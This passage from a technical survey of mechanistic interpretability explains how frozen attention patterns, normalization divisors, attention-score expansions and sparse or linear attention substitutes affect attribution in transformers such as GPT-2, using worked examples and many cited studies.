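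They then ranked the weights by how much each one changed the model's output probabilities on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, from a total of about 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage, so although a virtual weight exactly describes the connection between two units, data is needed to show whether that connection matters. Still, a random sample suggested that nearly half of all the virtual weights help the model at least slightly, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model.

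### What moved, but not why

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later repeats "Mrs". With frozen patterns, path expansion shows that an induction head copied "Dursley" from the earlier position and raised its logit. It does not show why the head attended to that position, because queries and keys determine the attention pattern, and the expansion treats the resulting pattern as a constant. Later methods that freeze attention have the same limitation. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread identifies it as a problem for attribution graphs, which trace how one learned feature influences another through frozen patterns.

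One alternative is to keep the softmax and split its input. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides every activation into a part that comes from the component under study and a remainder. It computes attention scores from the first part alone and applies the softmax to them. Suppose the full scores for two positions are 2 and 0, and the component contributes 1 and 0. The full pattern is then 0.88 and 0.12, the component's own pattern is 0.73 and 0.27, and the difference goes to the remainder. This gives a component some credit for where a head attends as well as for the information the head moves.

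On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand, the method ranked the heads in those circuits above the others with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It took seconds, while ACDC, which tests connections by changing activations one at a time, often took hours. The way the method divides the attention pattern is still a convention. A component that contributes nothing to any attention score gets a pattern of 0.5 and 0.5, because that is the softmax of two zeros, and any effect that needs both the component and something else counts toward the remainder.

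## Dealing with normalization layers

The sums of paths and components described so far either hold each normalization layer's scale constant or leave normalization out. A real transformer recomputes that scale for every token at every normalization layer. GPT-2 small has 25 of these layers: one before each attention block, one before each MLP block, and one before the unembedding.

### What folds into the weights

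For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the two common forms are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma,$$

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

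Most of this is linear or affine, and an analyst can move it into the neighboring weights. Suppose the next operation multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. If $n$ is the vector after the division, then

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = (W\,\text{diag}(\gamma))\,n + (W\beta + b),$$

so a new matrix and a new bias do the work of the scale and shift on every input. Centering is linear too. Subtracting the mean from everything that each component writes keeps the stream's mean at zero, and then $\sigma$ and $r$ are the same number. After folding, as Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, both layers reduce to $x/r$. This is not linear, because doubling $x$ also doubles $r$ and leaves the result unchanged.

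The equivalence matters because most of the detailed experiments use GPT-2, which has LayerNorm, while most open-weight language models released since 2023 have RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among them.

That leaves the division. Analysts freeze the divisor at its recorded value, ignore it, or train the model to do without it.

### Freezing the divisor

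Freezing requires no training, and the analyst still studies the original model. As with frozen attention patterns, the components' contributions add up to the true output on the recorded input. But predictions based on those contributions can be wrong about what would happen if a component were missing.

If two components write $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ to a stream with two entries, their sum is $(3,4)$. Normalization divides this sum by $r = \sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.54$, so the first entry becomes $3/3.54 = 0.85$. The second component wrote nothing to that entry, so deleting it with the divisor frozen would leave the entry at 0.85. In the real model, deleting it shrinks $r$ to 2.12, and the first entry rises to 1.41.

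Suppose a logit is the sum of the two normalized entries.

| Intervention | First entry | Second entry | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| Delete $(3,0)$, frozen divisor | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Delete $(3,0)$, recomputed divisor | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Delete $(0,4)$, frozen divisor | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Delete $(0,4)$, recomputed divisor | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Freezing the divisor makes the second component look more important than the first, but deleting either one lowers the logit by 0.57 when the divisor is recomputed.

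Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this effect while studying why deleting an attention head often does less damage than its direct contribution suggests. If $S$ is the divisor before the deletion and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

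where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. For the deletion of $(3,0)$, this gives $0.25 \times 1.98 - 1.25 \times 0.85 = -0.57$. The first term amplifies everything that survives the deletion, and it offsets part of the loss.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest, and the normalization divisor usually shrank. It fell on 91% of those tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, on 99% when the replacement was the head's average output, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. They suggest that a head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream vector. Across several models, they estimate that the change in the divisor compensates for around 30% of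 a head's direct effect. They had to cap extreme values to get an average at all, and they treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

Some interventions change the divisor less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that carry much of a model's judgment of whether a statement is true. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, instead of deleting it. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary swap changed the final RMSNorm's scaling by between −1% and +8%. They then looked at one later neuron in each model whose contribution shifted in response. Even with exaggerated swaps, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the shift, and in half the cases it predicted a shift in the wrong direction. Some of these neurons went from opposing the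 judgment to supporting it, which rescaling cannot cause because it multiplies by a positive number. A swap replaces the activation rather than removing it, so it is less likely to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend a frozen-divisor control for deletions.

That recommendation is consistent with the example above, because the frozen figure isolates what a component wrote, while the recomputed figure measures how removing the component affects the whole model. Rushing and Nanda themselves suggest freezing LayerNorm during a deletion if the aim is to keep the rest of the model close to its normal state.

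### Ignoring the divisor

An analyst who studies the weights without running the model has no recorded divisor to freeze, so they usually fold the linear parts of the normalization into the weights and leave out the division. At a given token and layer, the divisor is a single positive number, so omitting it preserves the sign of each contribution and the ratio between any two. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approximation, treating LayerNorm as roughly linear while tracing features through a small transformer trained on Othello moves.

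Comparisons between tokens are less reliable. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, roughly ten times its length at other positions. A vector added at the first position would therefore have about a tenth of the effect it would have elsewhere.

Simply running the model with constant divisors doesn't work either. Heimersheim replaced every divisor in GPT-2 small at once with an average value, and the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

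### Removing the layers by fine-tuning

The same model can adapt if the change is gradual. Heimersheim made one divisor constant at a time and continued training in between, so the model could recover from each jump in loss. He split the LayerNorm before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, and removed the value copy later because it was more sensitive. Tokens at the first position and end-of-text markers, whose residual stream vectors are much longer, had their own constant until near the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

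The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 small given the same amount of extra training. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates very roughly that a gap of 0.05 is the difference in loss between models with 117 million and 93 million parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but guessing would score 25%, so even a badly damaged model would have lost only about five points.

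Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. Their replacement layer is

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation at the moment of removal and stays fixed from then on. For GPT-2 small, the schedule was:

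1. Train normally for 20 steps of about 524,000 tokens each.
2. Remove the normalization before the MLP layers, one layer every two steps.
3. From step 44, do the same for the copies that feed the queries and keys.
4. From step 68, remove the copies that feed the values, one every three steps.
5. Remove the final normalization at step 104, and continue training to step 300.

GPT-2 XL follows the same order with wider gaps and loses its final normalization at step 722 of 800. It has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed 2.6 times as many tokens. A training penalty discourages differences in standard deviation between positions. An early version of the method without this penalty worked for GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

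| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These are losses on OpenWebText. The altered models beat the originals only because they had extra training on this kind of text, so the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned models that kept LayerNorm. On a version of the Pile without tokens missing from OpenWebText, the altered models had higher losses than the originals, by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the other three. Longer training did not eliminate the difference.

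On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was close to the original's. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average. They contained tokens that the fine-tuning data lacked, such as tabs and form feeds, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. These extreme losses probably occurred because a constant divisor, unlike normalization, doesn't limit the length of the vector entering each block.

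### What changed for the analyst

Baroni and colleagues checked direct logit attribution against the effect of subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalization. In the original GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. In the altered model it was necessarily zero, because everything after the final stream is affine.

The 49% may overstate the practical problem because the formula uses raw logits, and changing the divisor rescales the whole logit. GPT-2 small's raw logits are often so far below zero that a 1% change in the divisor can shift them all by about 1 while barely changing the probabilities. The error could be much smaller if measured on centered logits.

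Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of the method's errors. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation between two prompts. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with real swaps on 480 prompts in which the model must name the person who receives something. Averaged over layers, the error was very slightly larger without LayerNorm. The remaining nonlinearities, in the attention patterns and the MLP layers, are apparently enough to make the estimates inaccurate.

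### Confidence neurons

The clearest case of a model using the division for a purpose is a small group of neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons. They have large output weights, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, so they appear to do almost nothing when the divisor is frozen.

Suppose the final stream is $(3, 4, 0)$, the logits of two tokens are 5 times the first and second normalized entries, and the unembedding ignores the third. The divisor is 2.89, so the second token's logit is 1.73 higher than the first's, and its probability is 85%. If a neuron then writes 12 to the third entry, the divisor rises to 7.51 and the second token still ranks first, but its lead shrinks to 0.67 and its probability falls to 66%.

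Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. In the original model, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons had nearly the same weights in that model, but there was no LayerNorm divisor for them to act through.

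The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. The lost neurons are only part of the reason. Disabling them in a fine-tuned GPT-2 small that still had LayerNorm matched its entropy to the altered model's, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained.

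### Newer models and training without normalization

Because RMSNorm and LayerNorm share the same division, the algebra carries over to current models. Whether the training procedure does is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes from small models. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, trained transformers with RMSNorm and SwiGLU on simple children's stories. Each normalization layer computed a mixture,

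$$g\,\frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ a second learned scale. The gate $g$ began at 1 and fell smoothly to 0 during training, leaving a linear map that folds into the next matrix. For models with 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all the normalization layers except the last raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. Removing the last one as well raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%.

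The researchers found that the final normalization layer has a separate role during training. With the layer in place, lengthening the residual stream vector does not change the logits. Without it, a model that already favors the right token can reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits. If the right token's logit is 2 higher than that of the only alternative, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits cuts the loss to 0.018, even though the model has learned nothing more about the text. The logits did grow rapidly until they added a penalty that kept the vector near a fixed length.

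The method also worked on GPT-2 and avoided the extreme losses on the unfiltered Pile. On that dataset, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 with only the final normalization left and 2.65 with none. An analyst who can tolerate one frozen divisor may prefer to keep the final normalization. But none of these experiments removes RMSNorm from a language model with billions of parameters, and Kanavalau and colleagues identify the extreme activations of large models as an open risk. Baroni and colleagues report that some training runs failed outright and that the larger GPT-2 models needed a lot of resource-intensive tuning.

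Other researchers train models without normalization from the start, but usually replace it with another nonlinearity. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry, with a learned $\alpha$, and matches or exceeds the performance of normalized models. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses another S-shaped function, $\text{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, and reports better results than LayerNorm and RMSNorm in vision, speech and DNA modeling.

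Replacing the shared divisor with a tanh both helps and hinders interpretability. Components no longer affect each other through the divisor. In the example with $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, deleting the second component would leave $\tanh(3\alpha)$ unchanged. But when two components write to the same entry, the tanh acts on their sum, so their contributions to the output do not add. Freezing is also harder because each token has a separate nonlinear value for every entry of the stream instead of a single divisor.

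An affine replacement helps most when the goal is a proof. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 small, which raised the loss by 0.009. This model already had piecewise-linear substitutes for the softmax in its attention heads and the activation function in its MLP layers. Without a final normalization, the chosen token's logit lead over a rival is an affine function of the final stream. If every entry of the stream moves by at most $\epsilon$, the lead shrinks by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding weights. For example, if the lead is 0.6 and the sum is 20, the rival cannot overtake the chosen token while $\epsilon$ is below 0.03. Somani calculated such limits for a circuit that decides whether a quotation should close with a single or a double mark, and the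 smallest over 1,280 prompts was 0.015. Somani also had to replace the circuit's attention head with a short program, and presents the result as a proof about the constructed model, not the original.

### Whether the altered model explains the original

Heimersheim leaves open whether findings from a model without LayerNorm apply to the original model, and proposes studying the altered model in its own right as a capable language model that is easier to analyze. The paper also argues that because GPT-2 adapts so readily to losing LayerNorm, freezing the divisor probably hides little of importance. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that can learn to work without an operation may still have used it before, as the confidence neurons show.

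Baroni and colleagues found that the models differed internally despite their similar losses. In GPT-2 medium, the first position's stream, which is normally very long, shrank to a length between 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. The extra training itself caused some of the changes, since the confidence neurons also had less influence in the fine-tuned models that kept LayerNorm. But swapping activations between the receiver-naming prompts gave very similar results across layers and positions in all three versions of GPT-2 small, so information still seems to take broadly the same route through them.

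An analyst can find a candidate circuit in the altered model, where contributions to the logits are exact, and then test it by deleting or swapping the same components in the original model with normalization on. For questions about confidence or attention to the first token, it is better to start with the original model, because the two models are known to differ in both.

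## Explaining where attention looks

Freezing the attention patterns doesn't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. The attention scores can be expanded into an exact sum, much as the logits can, so most of the difficulty lies in the softmax that turns the scores into weights.

### Expanding the score

Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that reads (the query side) and $x_k$ the stream at a position it could read from (the key side). Leaving out biases and a constant scale factor, the score is

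$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

This is bilinear, so it multiplies out. If the query-side stream is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the key-side stream a sum of features with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, then

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\,(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j).$$

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, and the activations depend only on the input. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later says "Aunt Mary". An attention head at the second "Mary" computes its score for "Sue", and two features are active at each of these two tokens. Each cell of the table is the product of the two features' activations and a weight for that pair, which is invented for this example.

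| | Key: "follows Mary", activation 1 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 | 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

The score is 2.0 because the word before "Sue" matches the current word and, separately, because both words belong to an aunt's name.

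The terms can be any vectors that add up to the stream. Elhage and colleagues used the outputs of earlier heads. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same sum for features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder never reproduces the stream perfectly, so a complete expansion also needs an error term and a constant on each side.

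### Position encodings and normalization

Older models add a position vector to the stream at the start, so position is one more term in the sum. Most current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions. If a query and a key both equal $(1, 0)$ before rotation and each position adds 30 degrees, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one and 0 at distance three.

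The expansion is still exact, but $W_{QK}$ is now a different matrix at every distance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this by applying an equivalent transformation to the stream vectors. Position then changes the vectors instead of the matrix, so each head has a single fixed matrix, and one analysis of it applies at all distances. The algebra requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which the researchers confirmed in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

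Another approach separates content from position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) splits the matrix into its value at distance zero and a remainder that varies with distance. The relative size of the remainder measures how much a head could use position, not how much it actually does. If the remainder is zero over a range of distances, position has no effect on the head's scores in that range for any input. In four models, the measure correlated with how strongly heads behaved like induction heads.

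Finding out what a head actually uses requires running it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that looks for the opening bracket that matches a closing one. RoPE rotates only 64 of the 256 coordinates in this head's queries and keys, so the score is the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part. The head's largest weight fell on the correct bracket in 17.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% using only the unrotated coordinates and 0.04% using only the rotated ones, so this head finds brackets mostly by content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports that this varies by layer. Heads in early layers tend to attend to particular positions, while heads in late layers tend to attend to particular tokens wherever they appear.

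Normalization requires the frozen divisor from the previous section, once for the query and once for each key position. The query's divisor scales all of the query's scores by the same factor, so it can sharpen or flatten the attention pattern but can't change which score is highest. The key divisors differ between positions, so they can change which score is highest.

### What an induction head's key contains

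Induction heads show how much of a computation the attention pattern can hold. In the earlier example of "Mrs Dursley", a two-layer model can predict the second "Dursley" in four steps:

1. At the first "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes to the stream that this token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token.
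3. The induction head's key at "Dursley" contains what the first-layer head wrote there, so it matches the query and the score is high.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

Frozen attention patterns reveal only the last step, but expanding the attention score shows the rest. The decisive term in the expansion pairs the current token's embedding on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side. Elhage and colleagues checked this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also multiplied out the decisive term into a table of token pairs. Its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as expected of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves. This test was not circular, because they had chosen the heads for their strong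 connection to the previous-token head, and a strong connection need not have positive eigenvalues.

### Attributing scores to pairs of features

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which of the many heads to examine. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. Their procedure is:

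1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, and build the graph from its features.
2. For an edge that crosses positions, calculate how much of it each head carried. These amounts are the head loadings.
3. For the heads with the largest loadings, expand the attention score into pairs of features and sort the pairs by size. These are the QK attributions.

For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature in the next layer with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

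$$a_s\,a_t\,(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s)\,A^h_{ts},$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that the target's position puts on the source's position. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with an OV connection of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9. Another with a much stronger connection of 2 but a weight of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.4. The QK attributions then explain why the first head's weight was so high.

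The procedure needs features at every layer because the number of routes between distant features multiplies with each layer, as in path expansion. If every layer has its own features, each edge passes through at most one head at a time, and the calculation is short. However, edges then also pass through MLP layers, whose effects are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that put features on the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs.

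### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their earlier graph for this prompt had an edge from "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model copied the name. The QK attributions show that the responsible heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The heads that pass information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally" are also more selective than the previous-token head of a two-layer model. Their attention scores come mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title before a name" feature on the key side.

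To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that without this freezing, heads in later layers start attending to "Sally" and compensate for the change, much as later components do when heads are deleted.

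The second prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). A small group of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

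For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, 1945. Part of the attention score pairs this feature with the constant on the query side, so the heads attend more to correct answers whatever the query. Another part appears only when the context requires a choice between options. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the feature on B and adding it to A or C. They couldn't establish how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

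In the last case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Surprisingly, the model seemed to rely on these heads rather than work out the banana's color and compare it with the one stated. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones in the same way. The causal tests in all four cases are convincing, but they involve a handful of prompts in one model, so they don't show how often the method finds a clear mechanism.

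### Finding the features without a dictionary

Error terms are a weakness of any method that relies on a learned dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) work directly with queries and keys instead. They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct texts that place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box holds one of the objects, such as the jam. A model could find the box by the object's name or by its place in the list.

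To isolate order, meaning an object's place in the list, they averaged the product $q k^\top$ over boxes whose place matched that of the object in question, and subtracted the average over boxes whose place did not match. The main directions of the difference are those in which queries and keys match by order. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the order and identity parts of the key between the right box and another one moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. Each attention score can be split into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder.

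The method makes the remainder explicit, but the researcher has to know which features to look for. In tests on small artificial heads, it also stopped recovering the correct number of dimensions when the head had too few dimensions to keep its features apart.

### Competition between positions

All these methods explain scores, but the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the second score rises to 2, the first weight drops to 0.47. The first score still expands into the same terms, so the explanation for the drop has to come from the second position. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

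Conversely, a pair of features can contribute a lot to a score without affecting where the head attends. This happens when the pair adds the same amount to every score, because, as with logits, a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output.

Comparing two positions avoids part of the problem, because the ratio of their attention weights, $e^{s_1 - s_2}$, depends only on the difference between their scores. That difference can be expanded as exactly as the scores themselves. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses this comparison to explain why, in the receiver-naming task, a head in GPT-2 small attends to the receiver's name rather than the other name. The largest contributions on the query side came from two earlier heads that copy out the receiver's name, and the largest on the key side came from the first MLP layer.

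With many positions, there is no single obvious one to compare a position with. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) compared a position's score with the average of all the others, which is again linear. However, a position that is further above this average can have a smaller weight. For scores of 2, 2 and −10, the first position is 6 above the average of the others and its weight is 0.5. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, it is only 2 above the average, but its weight is 0.79.

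ACC++, developed by Franco, Rohr and colleagues, keeps the real softmax. It breaks the stream into candidate signals, each the output of one earlier component along one main direction of the head's $W_{QK}$ matrix. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some support for using these directions, with evidence from a toy model that they come to line up with features during training. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients of the attention weight, then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation, though not necessarily the smallest possible one.

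Tracing signals back through the whole model gives a graph for each prompt. On the receiver-naming task, these graphs averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small, down from 639 with Franco and Crovella's older method, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. Not all of this reduction is due to the softmax, because the older method also differed in choosing components and directions separately. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal, and tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, since a description only has to do better than chance.

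### Replacing the softmax with linear attention

If the softmax is the obstacle, one option is to do without it. Linear attention in its simplest form uses the scores themselves as weights:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

A position's weight no longer depends on the scores of other positions. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, raising the second score to 2 leaves the first weight at 2. The whole layer is a sum of products of three linear functions of the residual stream, so it can be multiplied out exactly, much like a bilinear MLP layer.

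In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how well linear attention imitates a trained model. They trained transformers to predict sequences of vectors from simulated linear systems, recorded the outputs of one softmax layer, and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them. When the vectors had enough dimensions, the models predicted almost as well with any layer from the second onward replaced. This did not hold for the first layer, which attends sharply to the current and previous positions in order to combine them, like the previous-token head in an induction circuit. The later layers seemed to fit a linear model to the whole sequence, which doesn't require sharp attention. Induction heads are at the other extreme because they have to pick out one match among many positions.

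Language needs both kinds of attention, and linear substitutes do worse there. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, explain the gap through the series

$$e^{s} = 1 + s + \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{s^3}{6} + \dots$$

Linear attention keeps only the term $s$ from the power series for $e^s$. For a score of 2, that gives 2, while $e^2$ is about 7.389. Adding up the terms through the tenth power gives the same value to three decimal places. In language models with about 300 million parameters, several versions of linear attention had clearly higher losses than softmax attention, and a series up to the tenth power closed the gap. Each term is a polynomial that an analyst could in principle multiply out, but for a head with 64 dimensions, the tenth power alone has about a billion billion products.

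The softmax's division was easier to replace than its exponential. Mongaras and Larson divided by the length of the head's output vector instead of the softmax's total, and the loss curves were the same. An analyst can freeze this new divisor in the same way as a normalization layer's. Some form of division still seems necessary, and *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that it contributes more to performance than keeping the weights positive. Replacing the exponential with a ReLU applied to the queries and keys separately, as one kind of linear attention does, made the models much worse with either kind of division.

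### Making attention sparse

Other substitutes keep the softmax but leave less of it to explain. The multitoken transcoders described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread imitate an attention layer with sparse features. Each feature moves information using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This can show that several heads work together to move one feature, but the patterns still come from the original model and remain unexplained.

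Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model itself by giving every pair of positions in every head a gate that is either open or closed. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates, automatically adjusting its strength to keep the loss close to a target. GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its connections between positions, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model. With so few connections, most positions in a given GPT-2 head don't read from any position. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 for the original.

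This made the models much easier to analyze. On a letter-sequence copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", 5 heads accounted for most of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", while in the original it took more than 40. The keys of those 5 heads depended on both "opposite" and "large" features, which is broadly the mechanism Kamath and colleagues found in a much larger model.

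The method needs further training, which Barez and colleagues list as its main limitation, and the resulting explanations describe the retrained model. Sparsity also doesn't remove the competition between positions. The gates act after the softmax, so a position with a closed gate sends nothing, but its score still counts toward the softmax total. If only the first gate is open in the earlier example, raising the second score from 1 to 2 still lowers the first weight from 0.67 to 0.47.

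## Measuring how much of an MLP layer is nonlinear

Freezing attention patterns and normalization divisors leaves the MLP layers nonlinear, which prevents path expansion through them. An analyst can replace a whole MLP layer with a single affine map that approximates it over many inputs, rather than dividing each neuron's output among its sources. If the replacement works well, path expansion can pass through the layer by multiplying by one more matrix. Otherwise, the analyst has still measured how much the model relies on the layer's nonlinearity.

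### Fitting and testing a linear surrogate

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text. At every position, record the vector $x$ that enters the MLP layer and the vector $y$ that the layer computes, before the model adds $y$ to the residual stream.
2. Find the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ that bring $Wx + b$ as close to $y$ as possible on average.
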